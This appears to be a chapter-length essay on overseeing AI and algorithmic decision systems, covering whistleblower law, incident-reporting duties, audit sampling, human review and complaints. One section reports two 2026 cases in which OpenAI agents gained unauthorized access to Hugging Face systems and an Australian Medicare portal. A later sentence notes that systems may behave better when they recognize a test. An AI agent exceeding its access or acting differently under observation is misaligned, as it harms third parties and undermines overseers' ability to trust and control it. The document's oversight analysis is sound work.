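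An employee who raises an alarm has more to lose than a journalist does. Her employer can fire her, and others in a small industry may be reluctant to hire her. Raji and colleagues mention Google researchers who lost their jobs in a dispute over their criticism of large language models, and reports that Facebook had suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. In 2024 the press revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign agreements not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the terms. Current and former AI workers then argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, and the law did not yet cover many of the risks that worried them.

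A 2019 European Union directive protects workers in companies and public agencies who report breaches of certain EU laws, including data protection law. Workers need reasonable grounds to believe that their report is true, and can take it straight to a public authority. If an employer then punishes a worker, the employer must prove that it had another reason. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has extended this protection to reports of breaches of the Act itself. But many of the Act's duties for hiring and credit systems do not apply yet, so a worker worried about such a system may have to show that it breaks data protection law.

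The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI workers. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect those who report dangers or legal violations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that develop the most powerful models, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

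This Act gives little protection to an engineer who discovers that a hiring model underrates women. Federal employment law may protect her if she opposes discrimination by her own employer, and California has a general law protecting workers who report legal violations, but neither was written for someone whose company sells a faulty model to others.

Many employees know too little to raise the alarm. A recruiter using a purchased model sees applicants' scores but not the data behind them, and an engineer at the supplier may never learn which applicants the employer rejected.

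### What operators gain by reporting themselves

The company or agency that operates an AI system often has the best records of what the system has done, but reporting a failure can bring lawsuits, fines and bad publicity. Suppose reporting a failure would cost a company $2 million, and concealing it would cost $10 million if somebody else revealed it. Concealment is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below 20 percent. If the law halved the cost of reporting for companies that report promptly, the threshold would fall to 10 percent. But if outsiders have only a 1 percent chance of discovering the failure, a $2 million report is worthwhile only if a discovered concealment would cost the company more than $200 million.

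Companies are therefore least likely to report their own failures in the areas outsiders can see least, even though an overseer most needs self-reports there. A company can also avoid having anything to report by not looking for failures. If the law punishes only failures that the company knew about and concealed, a company that never searches its records faces less legal risk than one that searches them carefully.

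### Two intrusions by OpenAI agents

Two incidents in 2026 show how much oversight depends on who is able to notice a problem. In both, an AI system did something its developer had not intended, though neither involved a decision about a person.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had not yet identified its own agents as the cause, and it revealed their involvement on July 21. The victim was able to raise this alarm without knowing whose agents were responsible. But Hugging Face is a technology company that could analyze the intrusion with its own AI, which few victims of an AI system can do.

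Afterwards, according to OpenAI (2026), the company asked two AI safety research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. This let outsiders check part of its account. But OpenAI chose the assessors itself, and the evidence that Raji and colleagues collected favors letting a regulator choose them.

The other intrusion had happened a month earlier, and its victim did not detect it. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. It retrieved some non-public data, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, and on September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's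 Medicare breach*. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the intrusion and at least 29 more to report it.

Services Australia could have noticed the breach, although patients could not. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the intrusion "might not have been discovered" without his company's email.

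OpenAI might not have discovered the Medicare intrusion either if Hugging Face had kept quiet. It found the intrusion during a review of its models' behavior that it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The review covered billions of runs and at one stage cost more than $500,000 a day, and OpenAI notified over 100 organizations of incidents. Hugging Face's alarm thus led OpenAI to search for victims that had noticed nothing, which no outsider could have done without OpenAI's records.

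Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had learned to share even partial information. The explanation is reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time, but the delay left the portal vulnerable for another month.

The alarm was then delayed further in Australia. OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the problem after five days, rated its impact as low, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard about the problem nine days after the email arrived. The Australian Federal Police later said it had not begun a criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

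Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, told the same inquiry that it had looked for unauthorized interactions between its AI and Australian government systems and found none. This may well be true, but the inquiry had no easy way to check. If OpenAI had given the same assurance in July, nobody in the Australian government would have known it was wrong.

### Duties to report incidents

Several laws now require developers to report serious incidents instead of leaving the choice to them.

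| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply the systems | At most 15 days after learning of a serious incident, and less for the gravest | Little effect before December 2027, when the main rules for these systems begin |
| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
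| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most powerful models | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

A 15-day deadline running from August 12 would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare intrusion by August 27, two weeks earlier than it did. It would not have affected the preceding 54 days, because the deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or confirms it. California's law probably did not require a report at all, since by all accounts the intrusion did little damage. The law covers incidents such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer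 in a way that materially increases such a risk.

California must also give members of the public a way to report these incidents, which adds a fire-alarm channel to the self-reports.

In November 2026 Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare intrusion. They include mandatory reporting within a fixed time, with some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly, according to HeadTopics. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying the Guardian, reports that the government will consider the reporting duty. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Protection would reduce the risk of penalties for a company that reports a failure it has found, but would not by itself make the company look for failures.

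The American laws concern disasters and the behavior of the most powerful models, so a company whose hiring model wrongly rejects thousands of women has nothing to report under them. The EU's rules for high-risk systems are broader and count a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, which could include discrimination in hiring. An employer that identifies such an incident must inform the supplier and the authorities. But the employer may see only its own applicants, and the supplier may not know whom its customers rejected or how qualified those people were. Unless one of them gathers and compares the results, the duty to report may never arise.

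## Inspecting AI systems directly

Legislators have reasons to wait for alarms, but an overseer can also look for wrongful decisions herself. The Dutch justice inspectorate did this with the algorithms that probation officers use when they advise judges, prosecutors and prisons. One of these, OxRec, estimates how likely a suspect or convicted person is to reoffend. According to Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), someone had swapped formulas in OxRec, so it had never predicted that risk accurately. The inspectorate calculated that the estimated risk was wrong in about a quarter of recommendations.

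Junior justice minister Claudia van Bruggen (2026) told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* that the probation service had used OxRec since 2018. An offender could hardly have discovered the swapped formulas from his own score, and one whose risk came out too low had no reason to complain. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid pointed out in its full report that many people who deal with the justice system are extremely vulnerable. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, the Dutch justice ministry, reported that probation officers had paused their use of OxRec and would resume once all the improvements were in place.

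### Ways to inspect

The most direct method is to re-decide a random sample of past decisions. The inspector general of the US health department did this for a 2022 report on Medicare Advantage. Reviewers re-examined a random sample of 250 refusals of prior authorization that 15 of the largest insurers had issued during one week in June 2019, and concluded that 13 percent of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The margin of error was roughly four percentage points either way, far narrower than the range of 9 to 98 percent that the 2024 appeals allowed. The sample included refusals whether or not software had played a part in them.

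Inspectors can also submit cases of their own. In a matched test, two cases are alike except for one feature, such as race, so a difference in the results suggests that the feature affected the decision. For decades, the US housing department has sent pairs of testers to ask about the same homes. Software makes such tests much easier, because inspectors can submit one file a thousand times, changing a single entry each time.

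A related method uses test cases with a known right answer. Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority presented four chatbots with invented voters whose views matched those of particular parties. The chatbots ranked one of the same two parties first more than half the time. They were giving voting advice, not making decisions about people, but the authority could have tested a hiring model in much the same way.

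Inspectors can use records of past decisions to compare outcomes between groups, as Sweden's inspectorate did with benefit investigations in 2018. Sometimes the decision-maker doesn't hold the necessary data. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk score to help choose which students to check for fraud, but it had no data on their migration background. In 2024 the national statistics office supplied that data for whole groups of students, and the comparison showed that DUO had disproportionately selected students with a non-European background.

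Reviewing documents usually takes the least work, since nobody has to run the system or reopen a case. In a 2023 review, the GAO compared 23 civilian agencies' lists of AI uses with the federal requirements, and recommended that 15 agencies add missing information and make their lists follow the guidance. Such a review can find incomplete entries, but it can't establish whether the software works, because a document describes what the agency believes or claims about its system.

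### One system instead of a thousand officials

Some scholars think police-patrol oversight should be more effective with AI than it was with human officials. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect, provided the law requires organizations to keep the relevant data and records. An inspector can then see what outcome the designers chose to predict and what information they gave the model. She can also change one fact, such as a job applicant's name, and rerun the model. A human recruiter asked whether a different name would have changed her decision can only guess, and she may lie.

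Caputo adds that correcting a model also affects more decisions than correcting a human examiner. If one of thousands of benefits examiners has an unusual bias, a court that overturns one of her decisions does little to improve other examiners' decisions, and may not even change how she decides her next case. If the court orders the agency to fix a model, the correction affects every case the model handles from then on.

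Suppose an agency has 1,000 examiners, and inspectors want to be confident that none gets more than one case in 100 wrong. They need to check about 300 cases from each examiner, or 300,000 in all. They could estimate the average error rate by checking 300 cases from the whole agency, but could easily miss a few very bad examiners. If a single model makes all the decisions alone, they need to check only about 300 cases to be equally confident about it.

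Uniformity spreads faults as widely as it spreads corrections. OxRec's swapped formulas affected assessments for years, and repairing them does not undo the advice that judges have already received. Caputo points out that a court might hesitate to cancel every decision a faulty system has made, because this could leave millions of people waiting for new decisions, including many whom the fault never affected. He suggests that courts may often do better to let the decisions stand while the agency repairs the system, unless it has systematically refused people who qualified.

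In the past, Caputo argues, the cost of checking the government rose at least as fast as the government's complexity. His larger claim is that AI could break this pattern because auditors can design a test once and reuse it across systems and cases. He accepts that he may be wrong, and writes that if the cost of audits rises in proportion to the complexity of the models, his proposals will only add another layer of procedure. No government has yet run inspections on a large enough scale to settle the question.

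### How many cases to check

Suppose inspectors redo 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when p is 0.99 percent and lower when p is higher. The inspectors can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent.

When inspectors find no errors, they can estimate the upper limit on the error rate by dividing three by the number of cases, a shortcut known as the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), because a treatment that has harmed none of its first 300 patients may still harm one in 100. If the inspectors find one error in 300 cases, the upper limit rises from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

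Because the formula does not include the total number of decisions, a sample of 300 is as informative about a system that makes 100 million decisions a year as about one that makes 100,000. This is the main reason inspecting a large AI system can be cheap. But a large system can harm many people even at an error rate so low that a small sample is unlikely to detect it.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, all without error | Wrong decisions at that rate, out of 10 million |
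|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 500,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 |

If redoing a case takes an hour, checking 300 cases takes one person about two months. Checking 30,000 takes nearly 17 years of work.

Errors that fall on a small group are also easy to miss. Suppose a system wrongly refuses one in five applicants from a group that makes up 2 percent of the total, and makes no other mistakes. The overall error rate is 0.4 percent, and a random sample of 300 applicants has a 30 percent chance of containing no errors. On average, only six people in the sample belong to the group. To rule out a 1 percent error rate within the group, inspectors must first suspect that group and then draw about 300 cases from it.

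### Finding the systems

Inspectors can't sample decisions from a system they don't know about. US federal agencies have had to list their AI uses since a 2020 executive order (Brookings, *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*). The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026). Caputo counts 445 "high-impact" uses, which federal policy defines as those where AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety.

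This is far more than outsiders knew a few years ago. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, cites a 2020 study that found 157 uses and a later GAO survey that found more than 1,200 current and planned ones. He thought both counts were probably incomplete. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, told FedScoop that the latest increase probably reflected better reporting, new uses and an exceptional jump at NASA.

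The inventory still has gaps. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), issued by OMB, the White House budget office, lets agencies certify that they use certain ordinary commercial products without listing each use, and it does not require the Defense Department or intelligence agencies to list their uses. Other agencies must list every high-impact use, but FedScoop found that the number they disclose varies widely. The Justice Department says its inventory is incomplete because it withheld some information under laws and policies that restrict sharing, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. The department's entries include facial recognition, which would be very important to inspect.

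An agency also has some freedom to decide which systems count as high-impact. It can exclude a system if it regards its employees' judgment as the principal basis for a decision, much as a New York employer can keep its hiring software outside the city's audit law.

European registers have a similar problem. The AI Act will require most suppliers of high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them, to register in an EU database, but the public won't be able to see the entries on policing and migration. It can also be unclear whether a tool counts as AI. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues) uses OxRec to explore where classical statistics ends and AI begins under the Act. If OxRec counts as statistics, the Act's duties won't apply to it, although a wrong score would harm an offender just as much. The Dutch justice ministry is avoiding this difficulty by having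 every organization under it publish its algorithms in a national register.

### Deciding what counts as an error

Once inspectors have a system's decisions, they need a standard to judge them by. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) treats choosing a standard as a separate stage of an audit, before measuring anything. Karanicolas complains that American policy on government AI lacks clear performance standards and working definitions of words such as "fair", "safe" and "explainable".

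Some decisions are harder to inspect than others. Two careful inspectors should agree on whether a claimant earned less than the legal limit, because that question has a right answer. Caputo thinks AI and statistical checks are best suited to decisions of this kind, where officials apply fairly definite criteria to large numbers of cases. He is much more cautious about decisions that depend on values, such as how to weigh privacy against security, because a technical audit could make a political choice look neutral.

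The inspection of OxRec found both kinds of problem. Anyone would call the swapped formulas a mistake. But the inspectorate also objected that OxRec's use of income and a neighborhood score might lead to indirect discrimination. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2026), the law can allow distinctions based on these factors under strict conditions, and the probation service is looking into the matter. The inspectors could not find out whether those conditions are met just by examining more cases.

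Predictions are also hard to check because a single outcome can't show whether a risk score was accurate. If a system gives someone a 20 percent risk of reoffending, inspectors have to follow many people with that score and see whether about a fifth of them reoffend, which takes years.

Inspectors also make mistakes. If they recognize only half of the errors they look at, finding none in 300 cases rules out an error rate above about 2 percent, instead of about 1 percent if they caught every error. Inspectors who work quickly, or who see the model's answer before forming their own, could miss more than half of the errors.

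### Access and updates

Birhane and colleagues found that auditors who have no contract with a company usually struggle to get the information they need. A public authority can demand access, but the agency or employer under inspection may not have what the inspectors want, because the system's supplier often keeps the training data and code.

Caputo proposes that agencies settle this before they start using a system. Each would keep a "Model and System Dossier" that records what the system is for, what data its developers used, how well it performs for different groups, how the agency monitors it, who is responsible for it and how it has changed. The dossier would also list the agency's rights to audit the supplier, and it would explain anything the supplier insists on keeping secret. Courts would treat the technical side of a decision as presumptively reasonable if the agency had kept a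 proper dossier and obtained an independent audit. A challenger could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit had missed.

This would give agencies a good reason to allow inspection, but it would also make courts depend heavily on the auditors. Caputo wants audit units inside agencies. Because an agency's own auditors may share its blind spots, Caputo also wants outside checks by bodies such as the GAO and a central office to examine the systems with the greatest impact.

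An inspection covers only the version of the system that the inspectors saw. If the supplier retrains the model the following month, the 300 correct decisions are weak evidence about the new version. Repeating the whole inspection after every small update would be wasteful, so Caputo would require new notice and an updated dossier only after a material change. Signs of a material change include a shift in how many people the system refuses, in the factors that drive its results, or in how it treats particular groups.

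Inspectors could detect many such changes by keeping a fixed set of old cases and running them through both versions. If 100,000 old cases produce 2,000 different results, the inspectors know which decisions the update affected and can sample from those. This works only if the old cases resemble the new ones. Caputo gives the example of a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic, which may handle claims about long COVID badly.

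A company or its AI system may also behave better when it recognizes a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests.

### Staff and powers

A rough calculation suggests that basic inspections of the federal government's most important AI systems are affordable. Suppose all 445 high-impact uses are in operation, inspectors check 300 decisions from each once a year, and each check takes an hour. The checks would take 133,500 hours a year, which is the work of about 74 full-time inspectors at 1,800 hours each. If material changes to the systems meant repeating the checks every quarter, the government would need about 300 inspectors.

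Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 at every system would take more than 7,400 inspectors. The hour per case is also a guess. Checking an address might take five minutes, while a disputed medical claim could take a doctor a day. The calculation leaves out private companies, which make most hiring and lending decisions.

Once the main duties of the European Union's AI Act apply in December 2027, the national authorities that enforce it will be able to demand a high-risk system's documentation from its supplier, along with the data used to train and test it. They will also be able to obtain the source code if they need it to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. Most breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Data protection authorities can already use the GDPR to audit organizations that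 process personal data and to enter their premises.

Staffing is a weaker point. The Act requires member states to give these authorities enough permanently available staff who understand AI, data and fundamental rights, but it sets no minimum number. Several countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but it mainly supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities are responsible for most hiring and benefits systems.

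### Human review of single decisions

When many governments call for oversight of AI, they mean having an employee check each recommendation before it takes effect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this real-time review from systemic oversight, in which someone examines results over many cases and can have the system redesigned. A radiologist who corrects one AI-written report is doing real-time review, while a hospital engineer who notices that the reports have grown less accurate since last year is doing systemic oversight, which is much closer to a police patrol.

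In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws and policy documents that call for human review. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that most research gives little reason to think people can do what any of these policies require of them.

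People often defer to software even when they have been told to check it. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but they tend to do so to detain people whom the software recommended for release, and they are often harsher toward Black defendants than toward White defendants with the same score. Green acknowledges, however, that child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

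A reviewer who often overrides the software may look careful without catching many of its mistakes. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer reverses 100 of them. If he picks those 100 at random, he will on average correct five errors and create 95 new ones, raising the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 140.

Green worries more that having a human reviewer makes a bad system seem acceptable. Officials can adopt a faulty algorithm because a human makes the final decision, then blame that human when something goes wrong. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it must justify that use in writing, with evidence that the proposed human review works, and get approval through a public, democratic process. Much of his evidence concerns risk scores and older decision aids. People may review newer systems better or worse, and his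 proposal would require agencies to find out which.

Inspectors therefore need to examine the reviewers as well as the model. Busuioc similarly argues that when government decisions combine the two, overseers have to look at both how the algorithm reached its result and what officials then did with it. Caputo suggests random audits of how officials respond to recommendations, including whether they approve them faster than anyone could read the files. Checking reviewers removes some of the advantage of having only one system to inspect, because if 1,000 employees can each overrule the model, inspectors have to check all 1,000 as well.

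### AI tools for legislators

Caputo also wants legislators to use AI to examine agencies. Congress depends on records that the agencies produce. He imagines a tool that holds the full record of every major rule and answers questions in ordinary language. An aide could ask what assumptions a cost estimate relies on, and how the conclusion would change if the agency had valued future harms differently. The tool could also learn what a particular member cares about and flag new rules that affect it. Congress could then step in without waiting for an interest group to raise the alarm or a lawsuit to expose the problem years later.

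Caputo warns that an agency in control of the tool could design it to play down the costs of its own proposals. The GAO, the Congressional Research Service or the Congressional Budget Office could build and run it instead. Language models make things up, so he would have their answers cite passages in the record that a person can check.

Such a tool would be most useful for examining rules, which come with a long written record, and less useful for finding wrongful individual decisions. A benefits agency's documents might describe its fraud model in detail without mentioning the claimants the model wrongly flagged, so Congress would still need someone to draw a sample of cases.

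Caputo concedes that the tool could not make legislators want to use it. It would make inspection easier for those who already want to inspect, but others may find that oversight hurts them politically, or may prefer to leave an unpopular decision to an agency they can blame for it.

### When each overseer leaves the work to another

Even overseers who want a system inspected may each hope that another will do it. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) models two legislative committees that oversee the same agency. Each can pay for an audit that might uncover the truth. Each committee also learns what the other finds, so each is tempted to save its money. The committees can do too little oversight even though they want the same things from the agency. The argument applies to fire alarms as well as patrols, because responding to a complaint also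 takes time and resources.

His most surprising result is that better audits can make matters worse. Suppose that discovering the truth is worth $100,000 to each of two committees and that an audit costs $20,000. If each audit has a 70 percent chance of success, two independent audits find the truth 91 percent of the time. Even if a committee expects the other to pay for an audit, adding its own raises the chance of finding the truth by 21 percentage points, which is worth $21,000 to it, so both committees pay for audits. Together they gain $182,000 on average and spend $40,000, for a net gain of $142,000.

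Now suppose that AI tools raise the success rate of an audit to 75 percent. A second audit would raise the chance of finding the truth from 75 to about 94 percent, which is worth only $18,750 to the committee that pays for it, so one committee drops out. The chance of finding the truth falls to 75 percent, from 91 percent with two audits and no AI tools, and the committees' joint gain falls from $142,000 to $130,000.

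This happens only with certain numbers, and in other cases better audits help. Committees may also inspect for the publicity, which goes to whoever does the work and can offset the temptation not to inspect. But responsibility for AI is often divided. In the United States, an agency's own auditors, its inspector general, the GAO and several committees of Congress could all examine the same benefits model. In Europe, a hiring system may fall under a data protection authority, an equality body and the authority that enforces the AI Act.

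Governments could require one named body to inspect each high-impact system and share the results. Nobody could then assume that someone else was doing the inspections. But everyone would depend on that body's skill, which proved a weakness in New York City's reviews of hiring software.

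## Joining complaints to inspection

Even a body that inspected every important AI system would reopen only a sample of cases, and would never meet most of the people wronged by those systems' decisions. An overseer can find particular mistakes through complaints, but she can't learn from them how many other people suffered the same mistake and didn't complain. If she combines inspections with complaints, she can measure how many mistakes go unreported and use complaints to choose what to inspect next.

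### Measuring what complaints miss

Federal rules require American states to audit random samples of their own unemployment insurance decisions through a program called Benefit Accuracy Measurement. Each week, state agencies sample both paid and refused claims, and independent state investigators audit them, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025). *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) explains that the audits of refused claims include new interviews and fresh evidence. This matters because the original file may contain the mistake. In Georgia, for example, normal procedures could not have detected 73 percent of the wrongful refusals that concerned applicants' past earnings.

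The audits cover at least 150 refusals a year in each state for each of three broad reasons. The national results for 2023 were:

| Reason for refusal | Refusals | Share wrongful | Estimated wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little past work or pay | 1,430,307 | 11.3% | 161,000 |
| How the job ended, such as quitting | 1,406,929 | 11.1% | 155,000 |
| Other conditions, such as looking for work | 3,296,361 | 12.9% | 427,000 |

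Together, states made about 743,000 wrongful refusals, 12 percent of the total. These figures don't separate refusals that involved software from those that didn't. Estimates for a single state are also less precise. If 11 percent of a state's 150 sampled refusals are wrongful, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

With an estimate of all wrongful refusals, an overseer can work out the complaint rate, meaning the share of wrongly refused people who appeal. Suppose a state refuses 100,000 claims, and the overseer estimates from an audit that 12,000 of the refusals were wrongful. Claimants appeal 3,000 refusals and win 1,800 of those appeals. If every successful appeal corrected a wrongful refusal, the complaint rate is at least 1,800 / 12,000, or 15 percent. It is at most 3,000 / 12,000, or 25 percent, which would be the rate if everyone who lost an appeal had also been wrongly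 refused. The overseer can narrow the range by checking how many of the wrongly refused people in the audit sample had appealed.

Around 1987, the U.S. Department of Labor tried roughly this by auditing refused claims in five states. It found that about half of the wrongful refusals led to an appeal or a second look by the agency, and that the claimant won about 70 percent of those cases. The existing process therefore corrected about 35 percent of wrongful refusals. In another 15 percent, someone reconsidered the case and still got it wrong, and in the remaining half nobody reconsidered it.

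The first nationwide results, from 2003, were worse. The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers, reports that 14.7 percent of refusals based on past earnings were wrongful, and 9.4 percent remained so after corrections (NELP, 2015). Claimants and agencies had corrected about 36 percent of these mistakes, compared with 25 percent for refusals based on how the job ended. These figures may understate what people eventually win, because the U.S. Department of Labor's *ETA Advisory File* explains that the adjusted rate counts only corrections made before the investigators finish. Investigators are supposed to finish most cases within 90 days, and some appeals take longer.

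Audits and appeals can also confirm each other. In California, the audits found that 36 percent of refusals in the "other conditions" group were wrongful, nearly three times the national rate. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office separately found that appeals overturned half of the agency's decisions, about twice the rate elsewhere. Either figure alone could mislead, since the audit covered only 128 cases and appeals come only from people who choose to file them. But both are unlikely to be this high by chance.

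### Review that nobody has to request

Overseers can also reach people who stay silent by reviewing their cases without waiting for them to ask. Medicare Advantage does this at one stage. If a patient appeals and the insurer upholds any part of its refusal, the insurer must send the case to an outside reviewer, according to *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. CMS hires the reviewer, which has been C2C Innovative Solutions since May 2026. The reviewer must decide urgent cases within 72 hours and ordinary requests for future care within 30 days. An insurer that misses its own deadline must also forward the case, according to the *MA appeal chart*, a guide for medical providers.

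The automatic step starts only after someone appeals to the insurer, and few people do. In 2024 insurers fully upheld about 91,000 refusals on appeal, or one in 45 of all their refusals, judging by the figures in AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026). The reviewer also receives the partial reversals, but not the 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed.

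The step also ends early. If the reviewer sides with the insurer, the patient has to request a hearing before a judge, and can do so only if the disputed amount is large enough. If the insurer dismisses an appeal without deciding it, the patient has 65 days to ask the reviewer to look at the dismissal.

Between those two points, automatic forwarding makes a large difference. Patients in HealthCare.gov plans must ask for an outside review themselves, and KFF reports that only 4 percent of the appeals that insurers rejected in 2024 went on to one. The marketplace figures concern bills for care that patients have already had, so the disputes differ, but that can hardly explain the whole gap between 4 percent and nearly all.

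CMS could extend the automatic step by sending the reviewer a random 1 percent of the refusals that nobody appealed. This would add about 36,000 cases a year, well under half the number that insurers already have to forward. It would help the patients in the sample who were wrongly refused, and would show how often insurers are wrong when nobody appeals.

### Correcting the system after one complaint

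Software tends to repeat its mistakes, so a person who proves an error in their own case has often proved it for others too. O'Rourke describes a case in New Mexico, where a judge found that the unemployment agency had wrongly withheld benefits from 18 workers. The law disqualified people for one year after fraud, but the agency's system had extended the period. The agency could have found others with the same grievance by searching its records for disqualifications longer than a year.

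An overseer who upholds a complaint should ask whether the same error would affect anyone else with the same facts. If a clerk typed one applicant's income incorrectly, correcting her file is enough. If the system misapplied a rule, every file it applied that rule to needs checking. Australia's tribunal had no power to order such a check during Robodebt.

In British consumer lending, the Financial Ombudsman Service decides individual complaints, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order lenders to compensate whole groups of customers. Until 2021, many car dealers could earn more commission by raising the interest rate on a customer's loan, and few borrowers knew this. Some eventually complained, and lenders rejected most of the complaints. In January 2024 the ombudsman published decisions in favor of two borrowers, and within days the FCA announced a review of lenders' past practices.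 In October 2025, after the Supreme Court had ruled on related claims, the FCA proposed a scheme to pay about £8.2 billion in compensation on some 14 million loans. Lenders would have to contact eligible borrowers who had never complained.

The loss from the commissions resembled many that AI can cause, though no AI was involved, because each borrower saw an interest rate but could not tell that the dealer had raised it. The remedy was slow, with some of the loans dating from 2007.

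A complaint can also justify an inspection when it turns out to be mistaken. In November 2019 a software developer wrote on Twitter that Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The couple could not have determined whether there was discrimination from their own two credit limits.

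System-wide correction gives companies a stronger reason to get a complaint dropped. If refunding one customer costs $500 and refunding everyone costs $5 million, a company would pay the first customer $10,000 to drop the matter. The Australian government ended its first Robodebt test case in a similar way, by reducing the plaintiff's debt to zero. The overseer therefore needs the power to continue after the person who complained has settled.

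### Telling people what inspectors found

Inspectors who discover a wrongful decision can tell the person affected, who may then be able to get a remedy. The unemployment audits do this only for people in the sample. The 2023 sample contained about 22,900 refusals, of which roughly 2,700 were wrongful. Nationwide, an estimated 743,000 refusals were wrongful, so the auditors found about one in every 275.

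Even the people they found often got no money. O'Rourke's figures imply that states paid the claimant in about half the cases. In about a third, no payment was due because the claimant was ineligible for another reason or had not claimed the weeks in question. In the remaining sixth, the state could not act, often because its rules made old decisions final. Georgia did especially badly. O'Rourke writes that more than a quarter of its wrongful refusals based on past earnings could not lead to payment, but the table in the same paper implies about three quarters.

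A claimant must keep filing every week, even after a refusal, to be paid for those weeks later. Someone who believes the agency when it tells her she is ineligible may sensibly stop filing, and then lose the money for the unclaimed weeks even if the agency admits its mistake. For inspectors to help people like her, the law must make their findings grounds for reopening closed cases and excusing deadlines that people missed because of the wrongful decision.

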